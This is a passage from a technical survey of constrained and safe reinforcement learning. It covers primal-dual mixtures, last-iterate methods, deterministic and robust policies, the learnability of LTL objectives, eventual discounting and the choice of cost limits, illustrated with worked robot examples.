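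Sometimes the environment supplies the randomness needed to mix policies. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) concerns problems in which no single next state has positive probability, as when the robot's position varies continuously. Intuitively, the robot can then use a distant decimal digit of its position instead of flipping a coin.

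### Why primal-dual learning produces a mixture

A learner rarely starts with suitable policies A and B. It has to discover them and their weights, and the common way to do so is a primal-dual method, which alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) and λ (the dual variable):

1. Find the policy with the highest value of return minus λ times cost. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task with the reward r − λc.
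2. Estimate the expected cost of that policy.
3. Raise λ if the cost exceeds the limit, and lower it if the cost is below the limit, but never below zero.
4. Repeat, and return the average of all the policies found.

The example with A and B shows what happens. A is the better choice in step 1 if λ is below 4/35, or about 0.1143, and B is the better choice if λ is higher. Suppose λ changes by 0.001 for each unit by which the cost misses the limit, so A raises it by 0.015 and B lowers it by 0.020. Starting from zero, λ climbs until it passes 0.1143, and then the following cycle repeats:

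| Round in the cycle | λ | Best policy | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | A | +15 |
| 2 | 0.115 | B | −20 |
| 3 | 0.095 | A | +15 |
| 4 | 0.110 | A | +15 |
| 5 | 0.125 | B | −20 |
| 6 | 0.105 | A | +15 |
| 7 | 0.120 | B | −20 |

After the seventh round, λ is back at 0.100. The cycle contains A four times and B three times, which matches the optimal weights of 4/7 and 3/7, although no step calculates them. The method works because λ tracks the running total of violations. If λ stays bounded, so does that total, and the average violation shrinks as training continues.

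The policy from any single round is a poor substitute for the average. If training stops after a round with A, the last policy has a cost of 40, and if it stops after a round with B, the last policy has a return of only 6. Changing λ in smaller steps doesn't help, because the best policy is still either A or B.

Even knowing the correct λ does not guarantee a policy that meets the limit. At λ = 4/35, A, B and every mixture of them have the same value of return minus λ times cost, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with this reward could output A and exceed the limit by 15. Ding and colleagues call the belief that a fixed λ reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP the "scalarization fallacy".

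Le and colleagues use the loop to learn from a fixed set of past data, which may come from policies that broke the constraints. To decide when to stop, their learner evaluates the average policy after each round against the λ that is worst for it, and finds the best policy for the average λ. The best achievable value of return minus penalty lies between the two results. After 709 rounds of the example, with λ capped at 1, the results are about 8.16 and 8.36, on either side of the true best return of 8.29. The average policy then has a cost of about 25.14 and a return of about 8.30. The repair rule would bring the cost down to 25 by putting a weight of less than 1 per cent on B.

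*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) extends the method from upper limits to any requirement that a list of expected measurements lie in a convex set. Learning becomes a repeated game in which one player chooses a policy and the other uses a no-regret algorithm to update weights that penalise violations. The average loss of such an algorithm approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. As a result, the average policy's distance from the target set shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, apart from errors in the learning and estimation steps.

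In the grid experiments, the requirements include a short path, a low probability of hitting a rock, and nearly uniform visits across the grid to encourage exploration. The last requirement also applies to the mixture as a whole, so a robot can meet it by exploring only the left half in some runs and only the right half in the others.

### Methods that produce one final policy

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures because the learner has to store every intermediate policy. They also object that the constraint is guaranteed only on average over the random draw of a policy, so the policy the robot follows may violate the limit significantly.

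Storing ten thousand neural networks with a million four-byte parameters each takes 40 gigabytes. But a learner with good estimates of every stored policy's return and cost can solve a small linear program for the best weights and keep at most K + 1 policies. The 709 policies in the example are all copies of two distinct policies.

The second objection is more serious when a policy is drawn less often. If the robot draws a policy before every run, its costs average out to 25 over many runs. But if the manufacturer draws only once for each robot, four out of seven robots will permanently run at a cost of 40.

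Many users avoid both problems by simply deploying the last policy, which is where the oscillation does harm. Last-iterate methods change the learning problem so that the last policy itself converges. A common technique adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. In the simplest version of the example, the robot makes a single decision between A and B. With weight h on the entropy bonus, the best policy chooses A with probability

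1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 35λ)/h)).

This probability changes smoothly with λ. For h = 1, it equals 4/7 at λ ≈ 0.106, and an error of 0.001 in λ changes the expected cost by only about 0.3. For h = 0.01, the same error can raise the cost from 25 to 39, which is almost as bad as having no bonus. But with h = 1, a robot choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 takes the worse one 27 per cent of the time, even where meeting the constraint does not require randomising. The bonus therefore has to shrink as the tolerance shrinks, which slows learning.

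Ding and colleagues gave the first convergence rates for the last policy of a method that updates the policy and λ together at the same pace. They studied two such methods. One adds an entropy bonus and a similar term for λ. The other, an optimistic gradient method, converges much faster, but its rate depends on constants that, as Lu and colleagues point out, may be unbounded. Ding and colleagues add that tightening the limit slightly, as is done to achieve strict feasibility, can give a final policy with no violation.

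Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, a nested method that solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely before each update of λ. Their basic version averages the values of λ instead of the policies, which takes almost no memory because λ has one number per constraint. It then solves the regularised problem once more with the averaged λ to produce the final policy.

They also replace the inner loop with a single policy update and compare the results with earlier work, including a method by Müller and colleagues (2024). The table below shows how the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as the tolerance ε shrinks, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

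| Method | Evaluations | Increase when ε halves | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Runs of fixed length |
| Ding and colleagues, entropy bonus | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | One constraint, and runs must be able to start in any state |
| Lu and colleagues, single update | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | Finitely many states and actions |
| Lu and colleagues, single update after an accurate first solution | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times | Finitely many states and actions |
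| Lu and colleagues, nested loop | 1/ε² | 4 times | Must nearly solve a problem for each λ |

The requirement that a run can start in any state rules out ordinary cases, such as a robot that always starts at its charger. Lu and colleagues remove this requirement, which is one of their main advances. With K policy updates per update of λ, the exponent in their result is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, or about 2.4 when K = 3.

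These rates count gradient evaluations, not samples, so they can't be compared directly with the sample bounds for relaxed and strict feasibility. Lu and colleagues also cover large state spaces, but only when the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of given features and those features are accurate enough. Their result does not cover deep neural networks, which most practical systems use. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the wider goal as last-iterate guarantees that handle several constraints and do not depend on the number of states and actions.

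A last-iterate policy usually still makes random choices. In the single-decision example, it chooses A with probability 4/7 and produces exactly the same distribution of runs as the mixture. Its advantages are that there is only one policy to store, test and inspect, and that the guarantee applies to the final policy from training.

### Policies without randomness

Some users do not want a policy that makes random choices. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are easier to predict, so agents that have to coordinate can rely on one another's actions.

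Removing randomness can reduce return. If A and B are the only deterministic policies available, the robot has to follow B and earns 6 instead of 8.29. A constraint tolerance of 2 would not permit A, which needs a tolerance of 15. Deterministic policies that use memory can provide trade-offs between those of A and B. For example, a robot that spends its first 28 steps in the corridor and then stays out has a cost of about 24.5.

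The best deterministic policy is also harder to compute. When policies can randomise, a linear program solves a known CMDP with any number of expected-cost limits in polynomial time. Restricting the search to deterministic policies makes the problem NP-hard even with one limit. With two or more limits, just finding a deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

McMahan's algorithm gets around this for a single limit by accepting a small loss of return. It reverses the problem by minimizing expected cost subject to a required return. The robot keeps track of a demand, the expected return it still has to collect. When it acts, it also chooses a demand for each possible next state. If the current demand is 8, an action gives an immediate reward of 1, and two next states are equally likely, the robot can demand 10 in one and 4 in the other, since 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. It sets the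 higher demand in the state where it can collect return at a lower expected cost.

The algorithm rounds the demands because there are too many to check them all. The rounding affects return but not cost, so the final policy still meets the limit. The running time is polynomial in the problem size and the inverse of the return tolerance. The algorithm complements McMahan's later result, which loses no return but exceeds the limit slightly. Both are planning methods for a known environment.

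Some constraints also remove the need for randomness. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the expected cost to stay within its limit after every history, not just at the start. A mixture can then meet the requirement only if every policy in it does, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

### When the environment is uncertain

Everything so far assumes a single set of transition probabilities, even if the learner has to estimate them. A designer who doesn't know whether the floor will be wet may want the limit to hold in either case. In a robust CMDP, the designer specifies a set of possible environments and judges both the return and the cost of a policy by the worst environment in the set.

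Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain why this undermines the usual method in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. In an ordinary CMDP, return minus λ times cost is a weighted sum over one occupancy measure, so step 1 of the loop is a standard learning task. In the robust problem, a dry floor may be the worst case for return and a wet floor the worst case for cost. The two terms then come from different occupancy measures, so no single reward can replace them. The usual proof that a suitable λ leads to the optimal policy fails for the same reason.

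Once-per-run mixing can still lower the worst-case cost. Suppose one policy costs 40 on a dry floor and 10 on a wet one, and another costs 10 on a dry floor and 40 on a wet one. Each has a worst-case cost of 40, but a mixture with equal weights has an expected cost of 25 on either floor. A mixture's worst-case cost is never higher than the weighted average of the individual worst cases, so the repair rule remains safe, though it may correct more than necessary. But the conversion to a single memoryless policy no longer works, because the ratio of occupancy measures depends on the floor.

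Finding good policies to mix is harder than mixing them. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with two environments where a gradual learning method can get stuck at a poor policy. Every small change that improves the objective in one environment worsens the constraint in the other, although a much better policy exists further away. With γ = 0.99, the poor policy's value can be at least 18 units worse than the best.

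The 2024 paper also proposed an algorithm meant to find a near-optimal policy anyway, but according to a later erratum, this main result is incorrect. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the algorithm itself can fail, so the proof cannot be repaired. In an example with three states, two actions and two environments, the algorithm stays close to a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy achieves 0.1. The 2026 paper also proves that finding a near-optimal memoryless policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others. A larger tolerance for error may make particular problems easier, but no polynomial-time algorithm can work for all of them unless P = NP.

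There is a positive result when safety has to hold in the worst case but the robot maximises its return in the real environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses prior data to build a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. It then constructs a shield, a program that restricts the robot's choices so that the probability of violating an LTL safety formula does not exceed a given limit.

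The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure it still permits. Suppose the budget is 0.05, crossing a wet patch makes the robot fall down the stairs with probability at most 0.2, and a detour is safe. The robot may cross with probability at most 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Each choice also assigns new budgets to the possible next states, and their worst-case average may not exceed the current budget, so the robot can save some of its budget for later. It can therefore randomise at every step without its small risks adding up to a certain fall. For finite models of the safety-relevant dynamics, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in every possible environment.

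## Can a satisfaction probability be learned to within a tolerance?

In general, no finite amount of data is enough. A transition too rare to appear in the data can decide whether a policy satisfies a formula almost always or almost never. A learner can meet a tolerance if it knows something about the environment beforehand, such as a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, or if the designer replaces the formula with a less demanding objective.

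### How a rare transition decides the outcome

Suppose the robot works on a landing beside the stairwell and slips down the stairs with probability p at each step. If p is zero, it satisfies "never enter the stairwell" with probability 1. If p is one in a million, it eventually falls with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Watching the robot for 10,000 steps hardly helps to tell the two cases apart, because even with p at one in a million, the robot would complete those steps without falling 99 per cent of the time.

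The discounted return is almost the same in both cases. If the robot earns 1 per step until it falls and γ = 0.99, its expected return is 100 in the first case and about 99.99 in the second, because the fall usually comes so late that the lost rewards have almost no weight. The sample bounds for CMDPs with discounted sums therefore don't depend on the rarest transition. A late violation, however, lowers a satisfaction probability as much as an early one.

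Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, derive a lower bound from two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g, has two actions, and must eventually reach a state h. In the first, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is.

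Until the learner sees the agent leave g, its data look the same in both environments. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within a tolerance of less than 0.5 of the optimum in both. A learner that has seen no exit can only guess, and in at least one of the environments it fails at least half the time. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability of failure is at least half of that. Keeping it at or below δ requires

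N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 230 samples for p = 0.01, 2,300 for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 10⁻⁶. The tolerance does not appear in the bound, so accepting an error of 0.4 instead of 0.01 does not reduce it. Because p is unknown and every sample size N is too small for some p, the learner cannot determine when it has enough data.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including an earlier method by Bozkurt and others that uses artificial rewards with several discount factors. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and estimated each algorithm's chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. For every p, this chance rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the number of samples needed for a chance of 0.9 increased steeply as p fell.

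### Which formulas are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable exactly when it is finitary. They call a formula learnable if, in every environment, the number of samples needed is at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the office within 50 steps" is finitary, but "eventually office", "never stairs" and "again and again office" are not. Formulas that are not finitary are unlearnable even if the learner has a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

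The proof relies on every other formula having a repeating pattern of labels that settles the formula one way if it continues forever. After any finite number of repetitions, some continuation can still reverse the result. For "again and again office", the pattern could be a visit to the office every few steps, and the reversing continuation a run that never visits it again. Yang and colleagues label the two environments so that waiting produces the pattern, one exit continues it, and the other reverses the result. Learning to satisfy the formula is then as hard as learning to reach h.

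Safety formulas are not learnable in this sense either, although a best policy always exists for them in a finite MDP. Requiring the robot to visit the coffee room at least once in every 100 consecutive steps ensures that a best policy exists, but the requirement is not finitary because it must hold forever. Limiting it to the next 10,000 steps would make it finitary.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a similar result for safety formulas. Their learner outputs a new policy after every training step. The standard they consider allows at most N of these policies to fall outside the tolerance, where N may depend on the size of the problem, the tolerance and the confidence parameter, but not on the transition probabilities.

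The proof starts from an environment in which nothing ever goes wrong and adds a tiny risk in two different ways, so that no policy is near-optimal in both variants. If the risk is small enough, nothing is likely to go wrong in the first 2N + 1 steps, and the learner then receives the same data in both variants. Each of the 2N + 1 policies it outputs is not near-optimal in at least one variant, so in one of the variants more than N are not near-optimal. For N = 1,000, a risk of about 0.00005 per step is small enough. The argument works for any N, so it also rules out a bound that grows exponentially.

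More accurate estimates do not solve the problem unless they are exactly right about which transitions are possible. Alur and colleagues adapt an earlier example in which the best policy for a slightly wrong model has a satisfaction probability of 0 in the true environment, although another policy achieves 1. Suppose the robot can either stay on the landing, where it never slips, or try to jump across the stairwell, which always fails. If the learner's model gives a slip and a successful jump each a probability of one in a million, the satisfaction probability in the model is 0 for staying and one in a million for jumping. The model's best policy is therefore to jump.

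These results are compatible with the convergence theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues, because that theorem only describes the limit of endless training.

### A known lower bound on transition probabilities

Voloshin and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the user knows a lower bound β > 0 on the probability of every possible transition. With β = 0.01, the robot on a given square either never slips into the stairwell or slips at least once in a hundred tries on average. They also assume that a simulator is available and that every step has a positive cost.

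If every possible transition has probability at least β, a transition that never appears in a large enough sample is probably impossible. The chance that n samples miss a transition with probability at least β is at most (1 − β)ⁿ. In a building with 50 squares, four actions and at most five possible next squares per action, there are at most 1,000 transitions to find. Finding them all with probability 0.95 takes about 990 samples of each state-action pair if β is 0.01, and about 9,900 if β is 0.001. The learner then knows which transitions are possible, but has only estimates of their probabilities.

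Their algorithm works on the product MDP in three steps:

1. Find the accepting components. An end component is a set of states and permitted actions that the robot cannot leave by taking those actions, and in which it can get from any state to any other. The component is accepting if it contains an accepting state of the automaton.
2. Plan inside each accepting component, looking for the lowest long-run average cost.
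3. Plan the way from the starting state to the accepting components, looking first for the highest probability of reaching one and then for the lowest cost.

Step 1 reduces a question about infinite runs to one about reaching a set of states. Once the robot is in an accepting component, it can visit an accepting state infinitely often with probability 1 by choosing at random among the permitted actions. Whether a set of states forms such a component depends only on which transitions are possible, so the learner can determine it exactly from finite data.

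In step 2, the lowest-cost behaviour may avoid the accepting state. Voloshin and colleagues give an example in which a loop between two states costs 4 per step but never visits the accepting state, while choosing uniformly among the permitted actions visits it at an average cost of 5. Like the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, the algorithm takes random permitted actions with a small probability η, which keeps the average cost close to 4. As in the two-state example, no memoryless policy satisfies the formula at a cost of exactly 4, so a cost tolerance is unavoidable.

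The number of samples needed for step 2 depends on how quickly the robot moves around the component, which the learner does not know beforehand. The learner therefore keeps halving the permitted error in the transition probabilities and collecting more data until a check on the estimated model shows that the average cost is accurate enough.

A user who sets β too high loses the guarantee. If β is 0.01 but the robot slips on the landing with probability 0.0001, the learner may treat a slip as impossible and the landing as part of an accepting component. The robot would then eventually fall. The learner can never confirm from finite data that β is low enough, because that would contradict the impossibility theorem, so the user has to set β from knowledge of the robot and the floor.

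### Why the satisfaction tolerance is expensive

Let ε_φ be the tolerance on the satisfaction probability and ε_V the tolerance on cost. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples for each state-action pair is the sum of three terms, one for each step of the algorithm:

- Finding the components: 1/β.
- Planning inside them: K/ε_V², where K is larger for components that have many states or that the robot moves around slowly.
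- Planning the way there: S²V̄⁴ / (c²ε_V²ε_φ⁴), where S is the number of product states, c is the lowest cost of a step and V̄ is an upper bound on the cost measure.

Halving the cost tolerance multiplies the last term by 4, but halving the satisfaction tolerance multiplies it by 16. Reducing the satisfaction tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the term 10,000 times as large.

The fourth power comes from the cost that step 3 assigns to failure. A robot that gets stuck outside every accepting component would accumulate cost forever, so the algorithm caps the cost at V̄/ε_φ. With this cap, losing ε_φ of satisfaction probability adds about as much expected cost as an entire successful policy, so the learner cannot lower its total cost by giving up more than that. If V̄ is 50 and the tolerance is 0.02, the cap is 2,500.

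A rough calculation shows how the cap affects the number of samples. Since every step costs at least c, a run can last about V̄/(cε_φ) steps before its cost reaches the cap. At each step, an error of ρ in the transition probabilities can change the estimated cost by about Sρ times the cap. The total error is therefore about

SρV̄² / (cε_φ²).

A tighter satisfaction tolerance thus increases both the size of the penalty and the number of steps over which errors accumulate. To reduce the total error to ε_V, the learner needs ρ to be about cε_Vε_φ²/(SV̄²). The number of samples grows with 1/ρ², which gives the last term of the bound. This is an upper bound for one algorithm and does not show that every method needs this many samples.

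The algorithm needed far less data in practice than in theory. Voloshin and colleagues tested it on a version of Pacman in which the agent must eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost. According to the theory, finding the accepting components alone takes about 350 samples per state-action pair. The algorithm found a good policy after 11 samples per pair, or about 66,000 samples for some 6,000 pairs. Its satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than a Q-learning method's did, with or without additional hand-designed rewards. In another test, where a car had to reach a flag on a hill, the Q-learning method with additional rewards did relatively well.

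The Pacman runs lasted at most 100 steps, so they could not show whether the agent would avoid the ghost forever. A learner with 11 samples misses a transition of probability 0.05 more than half the time. The guarantee does not cover the learned policy, although the policy may still be good.

Even a policy that meets both tolerances can be very slow. Voloshin and colleagues note that their policy for walking between the coffee room and the office may take exponentially long to complete one round. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or choosing costs that favour frequent visits.

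### A cost multiplied by a probability

The cost that Voloshin and colleagues minimise is

V = (J + w·g) · P,

where P is the satisfaction probability, J is the expected cost before the robot settles into the states it will keep visiting, g is the average cost per step in the long run, and w is a weight chosen by the user. Both J and g are averages over only the runs that satisfy the formula.

A low V can therefore mean that successful runs have a low cost or that they are rare. A policy that always succeeds at a cost of 10 has V = 10. So does a policy that succeeds in one run out of ten at a cost of 100, whatever the nine failures cost. This does not affect the choice among policies with the highest satisfaction probability, because P is the same for all of them. It does matter when interpreting V for a learned policy or comparing policies with different satisfaction probabilities.

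Dividing V by P gives the cost of a successful run, but the two tolerances can leave this cost quite uncertain. Suppose the best policy succeeds with probability 0.90, its successful runs cost 100, and the tolerances are 0.02 for the probability and 2 for V. A learned policy's successful runs then cost between about 98 and 105. If the best policy's success probability is instead 0.10, the same tolerances allow a cost between 80 and 150.

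### Deadlines and other assumptions

A designer who can't supply β can choose a finitary formula instead. If each step has probability p of a slip that causes a fall, the probability of falling within H steps is at most pH, so the learner can ignore any slip with p below ε/H. With H = 100 and a tolerance ε of 0.02, it can ignore slips with p below 0.0002. To see a more frequent slip at least once with probability 0.95, the learner needs about 15,000 samples of the action. Raising H to 1,000 requires about ten times as many. The designer doesn't need to know the smallest transition probability but has to decide how long the requirement should hold.

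Deadlines are awkward to write in LTL. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms, and that researchers have designed more concise languages for such requirements.

Another option is geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017. It keeps the temporal operators but makes each one expire after a random number of steps. If "always" expires with probability 0.01 at every step, a slip with a one-in-a-million chance at each step has only about a 0.0001 chance of occurring before the expiry. Rare events in the distant future then have little effect on the objective, much as in a discounted return. But this also changes the objective, because the robot must now reach an "eventually" goal before the operator expires, so a fast but unreliable route can score higher than a slow and certain one.

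Yang and colleagues mention two further approaches. An algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) has a guarantee that depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state, which the user has to know. An algorithm by Ashok and others (2019) for "eventually" formulas works within a fixed time budget and returns a policy along with the tolerance it can guarantee. This may be as high as 1, a tolerance that any policy meets.

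### Eventual discounting

Many algorithms replace the formula with rewards for visiting accepting states. Alur and colleagues review several such translations that preserve the optimal policy if a discount factor or similar parameter is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation without such a parameter exists.

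Ordinary discounting can choose the wrong policy even when the discount factor is very close to 1. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example with two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state, which the agent then revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers B whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). (The paper states the threshold as 1/2, its limit as γ approaches 1.) With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 60, so the agent gives up certain success for a 60 per cent chance. Raising γ makes this worse because it lowers the threshold.

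Eventual discounting applies the factor γ only when the agent visits an accepting state, so the time between visits does not affect a run's value. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often is worth 1/(1 − γ), and a run that makes exactly k visits is worth (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). In the example, A is now worth 100 and B is still worth 60.

Multiplying the value by 1 − γ puts it on the scale of a probability. Successful runs then count as 1, as they should, but failed runs count as 1 − γᵏ instead of 0. The error is small if failed runs contain few visits. Voloshin, Verma and Yue prove that the policy with the highest value falls short of the highest satisfaction probability by at most

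2 · log(1/γ) · m,

where m is the largest average number of visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. With m = 10, the bound is about 0.2 for γ = 0.99 and about 0.02 for γ = 0.999. The factor of 2 does not seem necessary, because the inequalities in the proof show that the value never underestimates the satisfaction probability.

This bound can be loose because m can be very large. Suppose the robot completes rounds between the office and the coffee room but slips down the stairs with probability p in each round. It completes about 1/p rounds before it falls. If p is one in a million, m is about a million, and γ must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.02. So the rare transition that makes learning impossible in general also determines how close to 1 the discount factor must be.

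If policies can randomise freely, m may be infinite. A robot that takes a reckless step with probability q in each round eventually fails for every positive q, but the number of rounds before it fails grows without limit as q shrinks. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, the scaled value is about 0.99, even though the satisfaction probability is 0. In a finite environment, m is finite if the learner uses only deterministic, memoryless policies on the product MDP, because there are finitely many of them.

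The bound applies to the policy that exactly maximises the value and does not account for errors from learning on finite data. Training episodes also have to end, so the time a policy takes matters again. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that leaves the office with probability 0.0001 at each step has a 90 per cent chance of never visiting the coffee room. It usually earns no reward, although it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

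Because the automaton is known, Voloshin, Verma and Yue can reuse each observed step as if the automaton had been in each of its other states, which makes better use of scarce rewards. A step into the office, for example, also provides data for the state "coffee next". This sped up learning in every test environment except a driving simulator. They judged the final policies by their behaviour because measuring a policy's satisfaction probability in a continuous environment remained an open problem. A designer working in such an environment therefore can't directly check whether a policy is within its tolerance.

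### Turning the formula into a weight

When the robot must also collect reward, the learner has to combine the two objectives. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, maximise

R(π) + λV(π),

where R(π) is the ordinary expected return and V(π) is now the value under eventual discounting. The weight λ acts like a Lagrange multiplier, but a single fixed value is supposed to be enough. Because the constraint asks for the highest possible V, raising λ further cannot push the policy beyond it.

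Their theorem requires a value gap, which means that every policy that does not maximise V falls short of the maximum by more than some fixed positive amount. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, any policy that maximises the weighted sum also maximises V, provided that

λ > (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ) · gap).

A policy can increase its return by at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), while falling short on V incurs a penalty of at least λ times the gap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must therefore exceed 20 for a gap of 5 and 2,000 for a gap of 0.05.

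Randomised policies can remove the gap. Suppose the robot chooses once between a reliable route with V = 100 and a shortcut with V = 60 that earns 10 more units of return. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, V is 100 − 40q, which gets arbitrarily close to 100 as q shrinks. The gap is then zero, and no finite weight meets the condition. But taking the shortcut with probability q changes the weighted sum by 10q − 40λq, so any weight λ above 0.25 rules it out. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' remark that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

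A positive gap does not guarantee that a best policy exists either. The two-state example has a large gap, because every policy with a positive η has the highest possible V and the policy that always stays has V = 0. Its weighted sum has no maximum, however, so a tolerance on return is still needed.

Since the gap is usually unknown, Shah and colleagues suggest that the user tune λ by raising it until the policy reaches a satisfactory reward for the formula. In their experiments, the trade-off between the two objectives became less severe once λ was high enough for the agent to learn to satisfy the formula.

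A suitable weight does not help if the agent never discovers how to satisfy the formula. In one environment used to test the CyclER method, the agent must keep visiting red, yellow and green regions while avoiding a blue one, and earns ordinary rewards in small purple regions. Without intermediate rewards for the task, the agent learned to collect the purple rewards and ignored the formula. CyclER lists the cycles through the automaton that pass through an accepting state. After each episode, it rewards progress along the cycle on which the agent got furthest. In three continuous control environments, CyclER found better policies that satisfied the formula than earlier reward-shaping methods did.

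## How are limits and tolerances chosen?

A limit on cost is the amount of harm a designer will accept, which data cannot determine. A tolerance is the amount of error the designer will accept from the learner, and it depends largely on how hard it is to collect more samples. In published experiments, researchers often take the limit from an earlier benchmark.

### Acceptable harm and acceptable error

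Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the limit as a human choice. They argue that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing the unwanted effect further does not make the system meaningfully safer. Where such a point exists, the limit should be set there. For example, if nobody can hear a robot through a closed office door, making it quieter has no benefit. Collisions with people have no obvious saturation point, since every collision avoided is a gain, so choosing a limit on them requires weighing harm against usefulness.

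Ray and colleagues prefer a limit to a fixed penalty because a designer can state the limit before training but can't work out in advance which penalty would produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

The tolerance raises a different question, which a short calculation can answer. In the building with 50 squares, relaxed feasibility takes about 200 million/ε² samples. Suppose a million simulated steps cost 0.10 euros and each unit of error costs the robot's operator 100 euros. The total expense is then

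100ε + 20/ε²,

which is lowest at ε ≈ 0.74, with about 370 million samples. If samples become eight times cheaper, the best tolerance halves. The limit stays at 25 throughout, because cheaper samples don't make time in the corridor more acceptable.

If 25 is a firm ceiling, a designer can give the learner a limit of 24 and a constraint tolerance of 1. How much return this sacrifices depends on how steeply the best return falls as the limit drops from 25 to 24.

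### The return-cost frontier

For each limit d, let R*(d) be the highest expected return of any policy whose expected cost is at most d. The curve of R* against d is the return-cost frontier. It never falls as d grows, because any policy that meets a limit of 24 also meets a limit of 25. Its slope is the return gained per unit of allowed cost when the designer loosens the limit slightly, or lost when the designer tightens it slightly.

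*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) calls a limit restrictive where the frontier is steep. Where the frontier is flat, a designer can demand less harm and lose almost no return. A limit of 25 can therefore be restrictive in one task and barely restrictive in another.

The slope at the current limit is a good guide only to small changes in the limit. The three policies in the mixing example have returns of 6, 9 and 10 at costs of 5, 20 and 40. At a limit of 25, the slope is 0.05, so the estimated loss from tightening the limit to 15 is 0.5 units of return. The actual loss is 1.25, because the slope rises to 0.2 below a limit of 20. Because mixing keeps the slope from rising as the limit loosens, multiplying the current slope by the size of the change can underestimate the loss from tightening and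 overestimate the gain from loosening, but never the reverse.

The frontier shows how much return is lost under a stricter limit, but not whether the designer should accept that loss. A steep slope means that added safety requires giving up a lot of return, but the slope doesn't change how unpleasant an hour in the corridor is for the people there.

### Measured frontiers in eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues (revised March 2026) measured frontiers for eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the four navigation tasks, a simple robot on a flat surface moves in a circle, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the four velocity tasks, robots with jointed legs move forward as fast as they can under a speed restriction.

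For each task, Spoor and colleagues used 25 fixed values of the Lagrange multiplier λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. At each value, they trained a policy for 35 million steps with each of ten random seeds. They used the average return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training as the points of the frontier. The frontiers took 2,000 training runs and a comparison of methods took another 480, for a total of about 57,000 core-hours.

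The frontiers have different shapes. In PointCircle1, where the robot moves in a circle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter above that. In PointButton1, it has roughly the same slope throughout. For Hopper, a one-legged machine, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

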